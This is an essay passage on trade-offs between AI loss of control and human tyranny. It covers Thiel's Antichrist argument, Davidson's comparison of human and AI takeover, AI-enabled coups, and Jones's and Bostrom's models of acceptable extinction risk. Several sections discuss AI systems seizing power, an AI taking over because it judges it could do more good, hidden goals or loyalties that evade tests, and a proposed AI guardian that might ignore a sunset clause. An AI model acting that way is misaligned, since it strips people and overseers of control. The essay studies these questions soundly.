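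Fanatics also weaken Hook's case for deterrence, which relied on Soviet leaders not wanting a war they might lose. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics may welcome conflict instead of treating it as a last resort. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though they admit many of their classifications are uncertain.

### Error or useful commitment

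Refusing to trade is most clearly an error when it causes more of the loss it was meant to prevent. Psychologists often use the example of a dam that will drive 20 species of fish to extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them but kill off 2 species downstream. Some people would not open it because they do not want to cause any extinctions. Similarly, a person who rejected every restriction on freedom would have to oppose wartime conscription, even if the country would otherwise fall to a totalitarian invader.

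Even so, people who hold protected values do not always ignore consequences. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students the dam question and two like it. Students with protected values gave lower numbers than the others when asked for the largest loss they would cause to prevent a greater one. But they accepted higher losses than the others when asked whether they would act at each of five levels of loss. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first question draws attention to whether to do harm at all, and the second to the overall result.

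So one survey answer doesn't show that someone cannot reason about consequences. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) even found that people with strong protected values were in one respect more consistent than people with few. Their choices stayed the same whether outcomes were described as gains or as losses, while the other group's choices changed.

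Refusing to trade can also be useful against an enemy who uses threats. Suppose an aggressor gains 1 if a country submits and loses 4 if it resists. Making a demand is worthwhile only if the chance of submission is above 80 per cent. A worse threat can raise that chance if the country's people weigh costs, but not if they refuse to. An enemy might think the readiness Hook wanted is a bluff, but people with a protected value will not recalculate when they receive an ultimatum.

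Evidence from Ukraine supports part of this argument. Surveys in March and April 2022, described in *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance*, found that experiencing attacks did not reduce people's motivation to resist and may have made them more willing to fight.

Russia invaded anyway. A refusal to submit deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it in advance and believes it, and nobody had run these experiments before the invasion. None of the studies here measures whether protected values prevent attacks. Historians could look for evidence by comparing the demands made of countries whose people were known to be unwilling to yield with those made of countries that seemed more flexible. They would have to include demands that aggressors considered and dropped, which are much harder to find.

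Commitment is also dangerous when both sides have it. If two governments regard the same city as sacred, both may mean it when they say they will never back down, so neither can resolve the standoff by calling the other's bluff. Symbolic concessions might help, but only if one government offers them before the fighting starts.

Atran argues that irrational commitment can bring a group far more success than anyone could reasonably expect. Some members die, but the rest keep their freedom or land. This gives a nation reason to value people who will not yield, as long as some of the nation survives.

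## Tyranny and loss of control as competing fears about AI

The Ukrainians in those surveys knew who was threatening them, but people who worry about AI disagree about where the main threat lies. Some mainly fear loss of control, in which AI systems gain power over humanity against its wishes and perhaps kill everyone. Others mainly fear the powers that governments would claim in order to prevent this, or a human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Each side tends to see the other's precautions as part of the danger.

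### Thiel's fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, believes that fear of catastrophe could bring about a totalitarian world government. He describes this as a fear of the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who deceives and rules the world shortly before it ends. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, he said that the Antichrist could be a person, an ideology or a system.

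Thiel began with two stories from the early twentieth century, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world. He thought neither author really explained how the man took power. Thiel's explanation is that since 1945 people have feared weapons that could destroy everything, so a ruler could win total power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. The same promise would have won him much less power in 1750, when nobody had to fear that a new invention would end the world.

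He based his picture of the resulting state on Bostrom's argument about dangerous technologies, which he read as requiring a world government with extremely effective police. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he said, the authorities would in some sense have to monitor every keystroke everywhere. They would also have to discourage unusual opinions, since these might lead a scientist towards forbidden research. He compared such a world to East Germany "with no escape".

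Thiel and Sam Wolfe made the argument again through works of fiction in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a late 2025 essay in the religious magazine *First Things*. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions in New York, and the United States and the Soviet Union form a world government in response. In the manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight hundred years and orders the execution of a scientist who tells the public about technology the government has suppressed.

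The invasion in *Watchmen* is a hoax, so people could escape that tyranny by exposing the lie. But in the Hoover interview Thiel treated the dangers as real and said the world was "sleepwalking into Armageddon", perhaps over Taiwan. If a danger is real, people who reject a world government still have to say how else they would prevent it.

Thiel's own suggestions are modest. He wants countries to keep trading but to be much more suspicious of international agreements, and he thinks people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate them. He also wants technology to keep advancing, because he expects a society without economic growth to become nasty and then autocratic. In four lectures on the Antichrist in 2025, he declined to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting it and told the audience to think for themselves, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's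 Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Like Thiel, Hook and Kennedy refused to choose between two disasters, but they had a policy for avoiding both.

History since 1945 also fits his explanation poorly. Fear of nuclear war was intense in the late 1940s, and Thiel and Wolfe quote a 1946 film that called world control of atomic energy a matter of "life or death". But governments also feared each other. The Baruch Plan failed, and after eighty years of nuclear weapons there is still no world government.

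Thiel might reply that part of the system already exists. In the lectures he named "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an Antichrist-like system, and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. These arrangements reach across borders, and governments could abuse them. But they fall far short of a state that controls what people think, and governments created them more in response to tax evasion, terrorism and disputes with other governments than out of fear of extinction.

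### A worse danger or a neglected one

Peter Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both extinction and a totalitarian world state, but should be "way more worried" about the Antichrist "because no one's worried about it". He was arguing that this danger is neglected, not that it would be worse than extinction. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic article in a Christian magazine, puts his view more strongly, describing him as warning about "the biggest threat of all".

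He took a similar position in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Matthew d'Ancona, a critic of Thiel, quotes him as saying that people who talk about existential risks should "also" talk about a "one-world totalitarian state". In the *Voyages* essay, Thiel and Wolfe present "better red than dead" as the philosophical answer to a choice between one world and none. They say a Christian who has to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon answers "Neither". Thiel does not rank tyranny as a lesser evil than extinction in any of these statements.

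Two of Thiel's other remarks come closer. He said that dangerous technologies may be even more dangerous not to develop, but he was predicting what stagnation would do to politics. He also pointed out that in the Bible the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway. He said there might be a world government and "somehow the AI still goes mad". Hook had the same worry, that people could end up both red and dead. This worry gives people who put survival first a reason to resist a world state, because on this view submitting to one would not keep them alive.

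Neglect is a good reason to direct more attention to a problem. If a thousand researchers work on preventing extinction and ten on preventing totalitarian rule, one more researcher on totalitarianism might well achieve more than one more on extinction, even if extinction is much worse. But knowing which problem is more neglected doesn't help a government decide whether to accept a higher risk of extinction to make tyranny less likely. For that, the government would need to know how bad each outcome is and how much its policy would change the chances of each.

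Some writers do worry about tyranny. Caplan wrote about a totalitarian world state in 2008, and 80,000 Hours has published a long article on the risk. Bostrom himself warned that the surveillance he described could help a despot. Thiel opened his second essay with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things), by saying that the Antichrist interested him mostly because nobody else was talking about it. In his reply, *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), the theologian Douglas Farrow called this justification odd and untrue.

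### Replies to Thiel

In his lectures, Thiel described Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. This is unfair to Bostrom at least, given his warning about despots. Lichtenberg (2026), Fortune's business editor, explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel thinks these people are naive rather than wicked, and that they are helping to build treaties and regulators that a future tyrant could take over. Lichtenberg also cites reports that Thiel has extended the charge to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

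Many critics find the theory suspiciously convenient for Thiel. Arc, an online magazine, summarises it as the claim that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like him. Lichtenberg notes that Palantir does best when governments don't regulate surveillance technology, that Thiel was an early backer of many AI companies, and that he had argued against regulators for decades before he gave a religious reason.

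This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not show the argument is wrong. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel's theology may be sincere. His better objection is that the theory makes discussion impossible. If everyone who wants to regulate AI is unknowingly working for the Antichrist, nobody can ask in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. A law requiring outside audits of a few large companies is very different from one requiring every keystroke to be monitored, and people who fear tyranny have the most reason to care about the difference.

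Farrow objects that Thiel and Wolfe offer a false dilemma. He says the only possible biblical answer to "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is both, because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and then dies in it. Thiel had said something similar in the Hoover interview, so he and Farrow disagree less about the order of events than about what would hold the Antichrist back. Thiel and Wolfe hope for new technologies as well as new miracles, and Farrow takes this to mean that entrepreneurs should be free to innovate too fast for any would-be world government to keep up.

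Farrow doubts that the entrepreneurs are safe either. He says Palantir takes in enormous amounts of public and private data, including data on the daily operations of police forces, and asks who trusts the entrepreneurs to be prudent when they don't trust each other to be. Douthat similarly suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's technology. Thiel said in his lectures that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

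A tyrant could easily ban other people's research and keep the tools that already exist. The world government in *One Piece* suppresses old technology while using a weapon that resembles a nuclear bomb. A company that sells surveillance systems to a government might therefore make tyranny more likely even if it never supports any regulation.

### What a halt would require

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. They accept intrusive enforcement because they think survival requires it.

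If the title is literally true, there is hardly any trade-off between survival and freedom, because a free country that built such a system would lose both. Even someone who thinks tyranny is almost as bad as extinction should then support the halt. Thiel therefore disagrees with them largely about the facts. He told Douthat that fears of an AI apocalypse deserved to be taken seriously, but guessed that AI was about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. On that estimate, a halt would mean giving up a lot of growth and accepting new police powers to prevent something unlikely.

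They could also disagree about how intrusive enforcement would be. Thiel's image of a monitored keystroke fits Bostrom's imaginary world, where anyone can make a bomb at home. Training the most capable AI systems, by contrast, currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count chips and visit large data centres without reading anybody's messages, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants. Each country could do most of the policing inside its own borders, so a halt would not need a world government.

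This answer is good for now but might not last. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If a dangerous system eventually needed only a roomful of chips, inspectors would have to search many more buildings. If it needed only a laptop, Thiel's description would be about right. Supporters of a halt would have to choose between relaxing it and policing people's homes. A ten-year halt, during which researchers learned how to control AI, would put much less of this pressure on them than one with no end date.

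Governments would also have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join. Sanctions might work against a small state, but destroying a data centre in a nuclear-armed one could start the kind of war that Russell feared. The halt would reduce the danger from AI but add some danger of war. Its supporters think this is justified because they consider the danger from AI much greater.

Some people who worry about AI find the problem just as uncomfortable as Thiel does. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, had tried to work out how the American or British government could adequately respond to technologies that favour attackers over defenders. To the commenter, every adequate response looked like a "dystopian totalitarian surveillance state". The comment appears under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a post about a different question.

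The commenter proposed that people monitor each other instead. Each person's AI would scan the other's computer for signs of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons work and report nothing below a threshold they had both agreed on. No government would hold a record of what everyone was doing. But a person who wants to build a weapon has no reason to sign up, so someone would have to make participation compulsory and act on the reports. A state would therefore still be involved, though it would learn much less about innocent people than one that read everything.

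The same commenter also wondered about a more powerful version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, serving as a temporary guardian of humanity under a sunset clause that let people vote it out. Claude's reply included reassuring remarks about limited power and human autonomy, but these are very weak evidence that it would be a safe guardian, since almost any ambitious politician could write the same thing. A sunset clause protects people only if the guardian obeys it, and a guardian strong enough to police the world would be hard to remove. The plan would guard against human tyranny by accepting the loss of control that a halt is meant to prevent.

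### Accepting risk to stay ahead of a rival

Many American politicians and technology executives oppose slowing AI development because they think China would continue and take the lead. They may agree that AI is dangerous, but they would rather accept more of that danger than let an authoritarian government control the most powerful systems.

The reasoning resembles Cold War anti-communism, which Thiel admires. *Reason* quotes him as saying that under it "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". He told the Hoover Institution that anti-communism had stood against a communist world state. He also called the United States a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, the force in St Paul's letter that holds the Antichrist back.

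Governments that built more nuclear missiles than their enemies hoped to deter an attack and never use them, but a government that wins a race to build powerful AI will switch it on. If its engineers have hurried and cannot control the system, disaster can happen without the rival doing anything. Both countries would then lose, because the AI would not favor the government that built it over the other one.

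Racing can still be the better choice if tyranny is bad enough. Suppose that a careful approach has an 80 per cent chance of keeping AI under control but leaves the free country and its rival equally likely to lead. Racing cuts the chance of control to 60 per cent but gives the free country a 90 per cent chance of leading. Assume that whoever leads shapes the future permanently, and count loss of control as extinction, with a value of 0. If t is 0.5, the expected values are:

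Careful: 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

Racing: 0.6 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.57

The careful approach is slightly better. If t is 0, so that permanent rule by the rival is as bad as extinction, the careful approach is worth 0.40 and racing is worth 0.54. The figures are invented, but they show how two people can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about racing.

They also assume that the free country stays free, which Farrow doubts. He thinks Thiel wants to help America restrain China even if America becomes more like China, and that wealthy Western entrepreneurs are already moving it in that direction through biometrics, surveillance and control of data. A government that treats AI as a race has reasons to keep its work secret, favour a few trusted companies and treat critics as disloyal. If winning the race gave the country a decent chance of becoming a tyranny itself,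 much of the benefit of winning would disappear.

An AI that nobody controls would also endanger the rival's leaders, so they have a reason to agree to limits if they believe in the danger and can check that the other side is complying. Thiel's advice about trade treaties would be useful here. A negotiator who expects the other government to cheat will insist on inspections instead of accepting a promise, as a more trusting one might.

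### Would a human takeover be worse?

So far I have treated loss of control as if it meant extinction, but an AI that took over might leave people alive and even treat them well. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compared such an AI with a human dictator and leaned towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

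Davidson first compared the average values of people and AI. People fall well short of their own moral standards, and he thought evolution explained why, because selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People also learn that they can sometimes gain by behaving badly when nobody is watching. AI developers, by contrast, can watch a system constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson found the models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

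He saw a weakness in this himself. Developers reward a system for appearing helpful and kind, which is not quite the same as being helpful and kind. He also expected future systems to spend much more of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a computer checks only whether they succeeded. That might produce drives like making progress every minute or avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. If an AI with mainly those drives took over, it could fill the future with activity of almost no value to anyone.

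Davidson also wanted to compare the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would, rather than comparing averages, because the average person will never try to take over the world. He was much less sure about the values of future AI than about human values, so this comparison could reverse the result.

Whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse can depend on which people or systems would seize power. On the earlier scale, where extinction is 0 and a free future is 1, suppose nine people in ten would create a future worth 0.5 if they ruled the world, and the tenth would create one worth 0.2. Suppose also that nine possible AI systems in ten would create a future worth 0.8, and the tenth would create one worth 0. The average is 0.47 for people and 0.72 for AI. But if only the worst tenth of each would ever seize power, a human takeover is worth 0.2 and an AI takeover is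 worth 0.

Davidson did not think the selection would be that strict. Whether an AI seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects laws, cooperates and lets people correct it (corrigibility). An AI with generous goals might take over because it believed it could do more good that way. So a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. If the share of worthless futures rises from one in ten to three in ten among AI systems that seize power, an AI takeover is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, well above 0.2.

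The kind of person likely to seize power also makes human tyranny a worse prospect. Davidson expected a successful dictator to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse. He acknowledged that such people often behave badly to get ahead, and might behave better once they had unlimited wealth and no rivals.

Sadism and revenge worried him more. An AI with strange goals might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no obvious reason to torture them, whereas some human rulers have enjoyed cruelty. Even a small chance of a sadistic or vengeful ruler can decide which takeover is worse. If one human conqueror in ten would create a future worth −3 and the rest would create one worth 0.2, a human takeover would be worth −0.12 on average, which is worse than an AI takeover that killed everyone. Althaus and colleagues' survey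 suggests that the wish to make evil people suffer forever is not rare, but it does not show how often people with that wish would win supreme power.

Davidson's last argument was about competence. He expected any AI that could take over to be extremely intelligent, so it would avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats, promises of retaliation and dangerous inventions. He thought this was "a very big deal", but conceded that a human ruler who followed AI advice would do equally well. Rulers don't always follow advice, though, and Stalin did not listen to it before Hitler's invasion.

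### Objections to Davidson's comparison

The LessWrong commenters disagreed most about whether an AI's goals would make sense to people. Davidson had argued that the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems learn, so an AI would probably care about things people recognise. A critic replied that AI systems trained by reward routinely learn goals their trainers didn't intend. One system meant to identify tumours seems to have learned to identify rulers, which were more common in the pictures of tumours.

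Another commenter pointed out that this is evidence of a different problem. A system that looks for rulers has the wrong goal, but people easily understand what a ruler is. The critic agreed and made a weaker claim instead, that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to express in human terms, but admitted there was no strong evidence for it. Even so, a goal that people understand can be worthless. In the example, the AI takeover is the worse of the two if more than three-quarters of the AI systems that seize power would create a future worth 0, whether or not anyone could describe their goals.

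The critic's second objection was that an AI takeover is much more likely than human tyranny to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead. Someone answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people to run his army and factories, but a dictator with advanced AI would not, and might replace nearly everyone with machines that were better company. The critic thought this unlikely, because people want most things beyond physical comfort, including love, admiration and fear, from other people.

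Though a dictator who wants frightened subjects is hardly reassuring, the critic also made Russell's point that people can recover from a terrible ruler but not from extinction. If a human takeover worth 0.2 has an even chance of giving way to freedom, its value rises to 0.6. An AI takeover is then better only if fewer than a quarter of the AI systems that seize power would create a worthless future. But the ruler would have the most advanced AI in the world, and if he used it to lock in his regime, the chance of recovery could be close to zero.

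Other comments argued that someone deciding whether to work on controlling AI should compare worlds where developers only just succeed with worlds where they only just fail, not the average future under human control with the average future under AI. Their work matters only when the outcome is close. An AI that developers almost controlled is more likely to have kept some human values, which supports Davidson's side. But if AI is very hard to control, a takeover is both more likely to happen and more likely to involve bad values.

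One reader said the arguments had left them thinking a human takeover would probably be better, the opposite of Davidson's tentative conclusion. That is a reasonable response, since so much depends on numbers nobody knows. Davidson's note is still a useful correction for anyone who assumes that AI is safe as long as a person is in charge of it. To narrow the disagreement, researchers could deliberately train systems that resist correction, then test whether those systems still behave well towards people when they have nothing to gain by it. If their other values usually survived, Davidson's guess would be much more plausible.

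### Obedience, coups and shared safeguards

Obedience and good values are different things, which creates a problem for AI developers. A perfectly obedient system would never take over on its own initiative, but it would help whoever controlled it take over. A system that acted on its own moral judgement might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also decide that people were too foolish to be left in charge.

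Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a report in 2025 on AI-enabled coups, in which people use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If machines had done the work of those troops and obeyed every order, the plotters would not have had to persuade anyone to attack.

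A partial solution is to train AI systems to refuse certain orders without taking any further action. A system that refuses to plan a coup, as the troops in Moscow refused to attack, has not seized power for itself. This would not stop plotters who could retrain the system or build another without the restriction, so it also matters who can change an AI's instructions and whether anyone else would notice.

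Many other measures help with one danger and worsen the other. If a government brought all advanced AI work into a single secure project, companies would no longer have to race each other, and thieves would have fewer places to steal from. But the few people in charge of the project would be well placed to take over the country. Releasing powerful systems to everybody would prevent that monopoly, but nobody could recall a system that later proved dangerous. Secrecy helps protect the work from foreign spies but also hides it from journalists and legislators.

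Outside inspection is more promising, because auditors who examine an AI for hidden goals can also look for hidden loyalties. A system that secretly serves its own ends and one that secretly serves the chief executive may behave similarly, performing well in tests and differently once in use. The auditors need to be independent of both the company and the government, though, since either might be planning to misuse the AI.

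Davidson's suggestions about training could also reduce both risks. Instead of having an AI write software alone and rewarding it only for finishing, developers could train it in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and occasionally check whether it had treated them honestly. He thought this would make the AI less likely to seize power, and more likely to create a good future if it did. It might also make the AI less useful to a dictator, provided its developers did not train it to be honest only with its boss.

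## How much AI risk different priorities allow, and who may decide

As with the race against China, people who accept the same forecasts can still disagree about how strictly to control AI. Suppose that fast development carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction but no chance of tyranny, while strict global control removes the danger of extinction but carries a 15 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. With lasting tyranny valued at t, as before, the expected losses are:

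Fast development: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

Strict control: 0.15 × (1 − t)

In this illustrative example, people prefer control to speed if they set t above 1/3, and speed to control if they set it below. Someone who sets t at 0.5 expects to lose 0.075 from control, compared with 0.15 for someone who sets t at 0.

Both people would choose speed if they put the risk of extinction from fast development below 7.5 per cent, and both would choose control if they put it above 15 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, so the two people would agree on speed if they used the median and on control if they used the mean.

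People might also risk extinction for things other than freedom. AI could make everyone much richer or help them live much longer, and researchers have tried to work out how much risk those gains would justify.

### Risking extinction for wealth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) when it would be worth using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He gives a year of life the value:

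u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. Death has a value of 0, and the constant ū makes living better than dying. Jones chose ū so that a year of life in the United States today is worth roughly $250,000, about six times a year's consumption of $40,000.

If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c, so a year of life today is worth 6. Doubling everyone's consumption raises that to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. People with these preferences would be foolish to take a large risk of losing 6 for a gain of at most 1. If γ is 1, the value has no upper limit, and every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however rich people already are.

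In Jones's simplest model, society decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk, which happens once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With γ at 1, that takes forty years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1.

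Jones admitted that he had made up these annual risks. In a second model, instead of assuming a risk, he calculated the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, growth in this model is 2 per cent a year and life expectancy is 100 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
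| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Moving from 6 to 7 forever would justify a risk of one in seven if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. But ordinary growth would take them part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

Longer lives raise the limits on acceptable risk so much because the value of extra years does not level off the way the value of extra wealth does. A person who accepts a chance of extinction to live for 200 years instead of 100 is risking years of life to gain more of them. Even someone who cares little about getting richer might accept a fairly high chance of extinction for that.

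Caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the limit. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less cuts the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, because the future that extinction would destroy then counts for more. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the limit from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. This second result depends partly on assuming a constant birth rate, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixed the number of births each year and did not discount the future at all, doubling life expectancy justified a risk of up to 50 per cent.

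That is still very high, and it holds only if the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medical research would double life expectancy a century later anyway, AI would only bring that gain a hundred years sooner. People who care about the distant future would then have little reason to risk extinction to get it sooner.

Another objection, made in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), is that models of this kind use γ to describe both how people prefer to spread their consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept. Someone could be very careful with their savings but careless about the survival of the species, or the reverse. Jones noted that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone persuaded by Parfit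 would think extinction far worse and want a lower limit on acceptable risk.

Jones also left out safety work, which might make it better to wait. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice for some settings where the original results had not shown this.

The model also doesn't include tyranny, since everyone who survives gets the full benefit of the new wealth. With γ at 2, infinite consumption adds only 1 to the value of a year of life. If losing their freedom would subtract more than 1, people would be worse off under a tyrant than they are now, even if they were infinitely rich.

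### Risking extinction for longer lives

Nick Bostrom had suggested that the world might need much stronger policing to survive its own inventions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he considered only the interests of people alive now. He compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

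His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives and doesn't kill them, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it increases their life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Here x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so launching increases life expectancy at any risk below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the medical forecast. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be only 33 per cent. Discounting future years at 3 per cent a year, as Bostrom does in some of his later models, lowers the limit with 1,400 years to about 44 per cent if life after the launch is no better than life now.

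A person facing surgery may be able to wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom also asked how long people should delay while safety research makes AI less dangerous. In his basic timing model, which does not discount the future, they should wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19 per cent. Reaching that level takes a little over nine years from 50 per cent and eight months from 20 per cent.

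If research halves the risk every year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3 per cent, which takes two and a half years if it starts at 20 per cent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch immediately at any risk below about 69 per cent, because they would gain too little safety before they died. Slow progress on safety is therefore a reason to launch sooner, though most people who want a pause would say the opposite.

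Bostrom's more detailed models usually recommend a short pause late in development. Researchers will probably learn most about making a powerful system safe once they can examine it, and these gains will slow after the first year or so. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

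Counting future generations gives a very different answer. Suppose launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and waiting fifty years would reduce it to 1 per cent. By Bostrom's figures, people alive now can expect an average of 1,120 more years with a launch now but only about 430 with a launch in fifty years, because most of them would die during the wait. If humanity might last a million years, the delay would take up 0.005 per cent of that time and reduce the risk of extinction by 19 percentage points. On this view, waiting is clearly better unless other dangers would carry about a 19 per cent risk of extinction during those fifty years.

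An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), models when humanity as a whole should deploy AGI. In this model, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the year's other dangers add. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be worth taking, and warned that selfish actors who wanted to survive would accept a higher risk.

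Bostrom's result angered some people who shared his earlier worries. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complained that Bostrom could distance himself from reckless advice by saying he had only explored one point of view. Häggström thought Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later. Bostrom had already noted in his 2014 book that focusing on living people favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book. In his introduction to the online post of the new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall.

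These warnings are a fair defence of the calculation, but they also mean that nobody should cite 97 per cent as an acceptable risk, because it is only the point at which average life expectancy stops rising.

Häggström's better objection is that the paper misjudges what living people want, since many of them care about humanity continuing after their own deaths. Bostrom argued that concern for others might roughly cancel out, because old people would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake and young people would hurry it for their grandparents' sake. This may be true within a family, but people who haven't been born yet have no wishes that could offset the concern living people feel for them.

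Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the years are divided among people. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that the risk could mean the share of people a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity and gave everyone else 1,400 years would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, yet hardly anyone would agree to it. In his later models, extra years are worth less to people who already have many, but at the rate he uses, this alone would lower the limit on acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

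His formula also assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living. If a dictator controlled the AI, the same medicine would keep people alive under tyranny for 1,400 years. Someone might think a successful launch is equally likely to lead to freedom or to a tyranny that is as bad as freedom is good. For them, the average value of a year afterwards is zero, so they would not accept any risk to live longer.

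### What the public says about AI and rivals

Häggström guesses that an average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. A survey could check this, but the polls below cover rules, speed and competition instead. They indicate which way people lean, but not how much risk they would accept.

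Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of American adults in a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. But the question did not mention a rival, and because it covered both AI safety and data security, some people who supported the rules may have been thinking of stolen passwords.

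Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters from early April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead in AI, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive, but most also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress.

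Other polls found the same mix of wishes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise concluded that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China. People can consistently want to stay ahead and to slow down if they hope China will slow down too, but a government may have to choose between the two.

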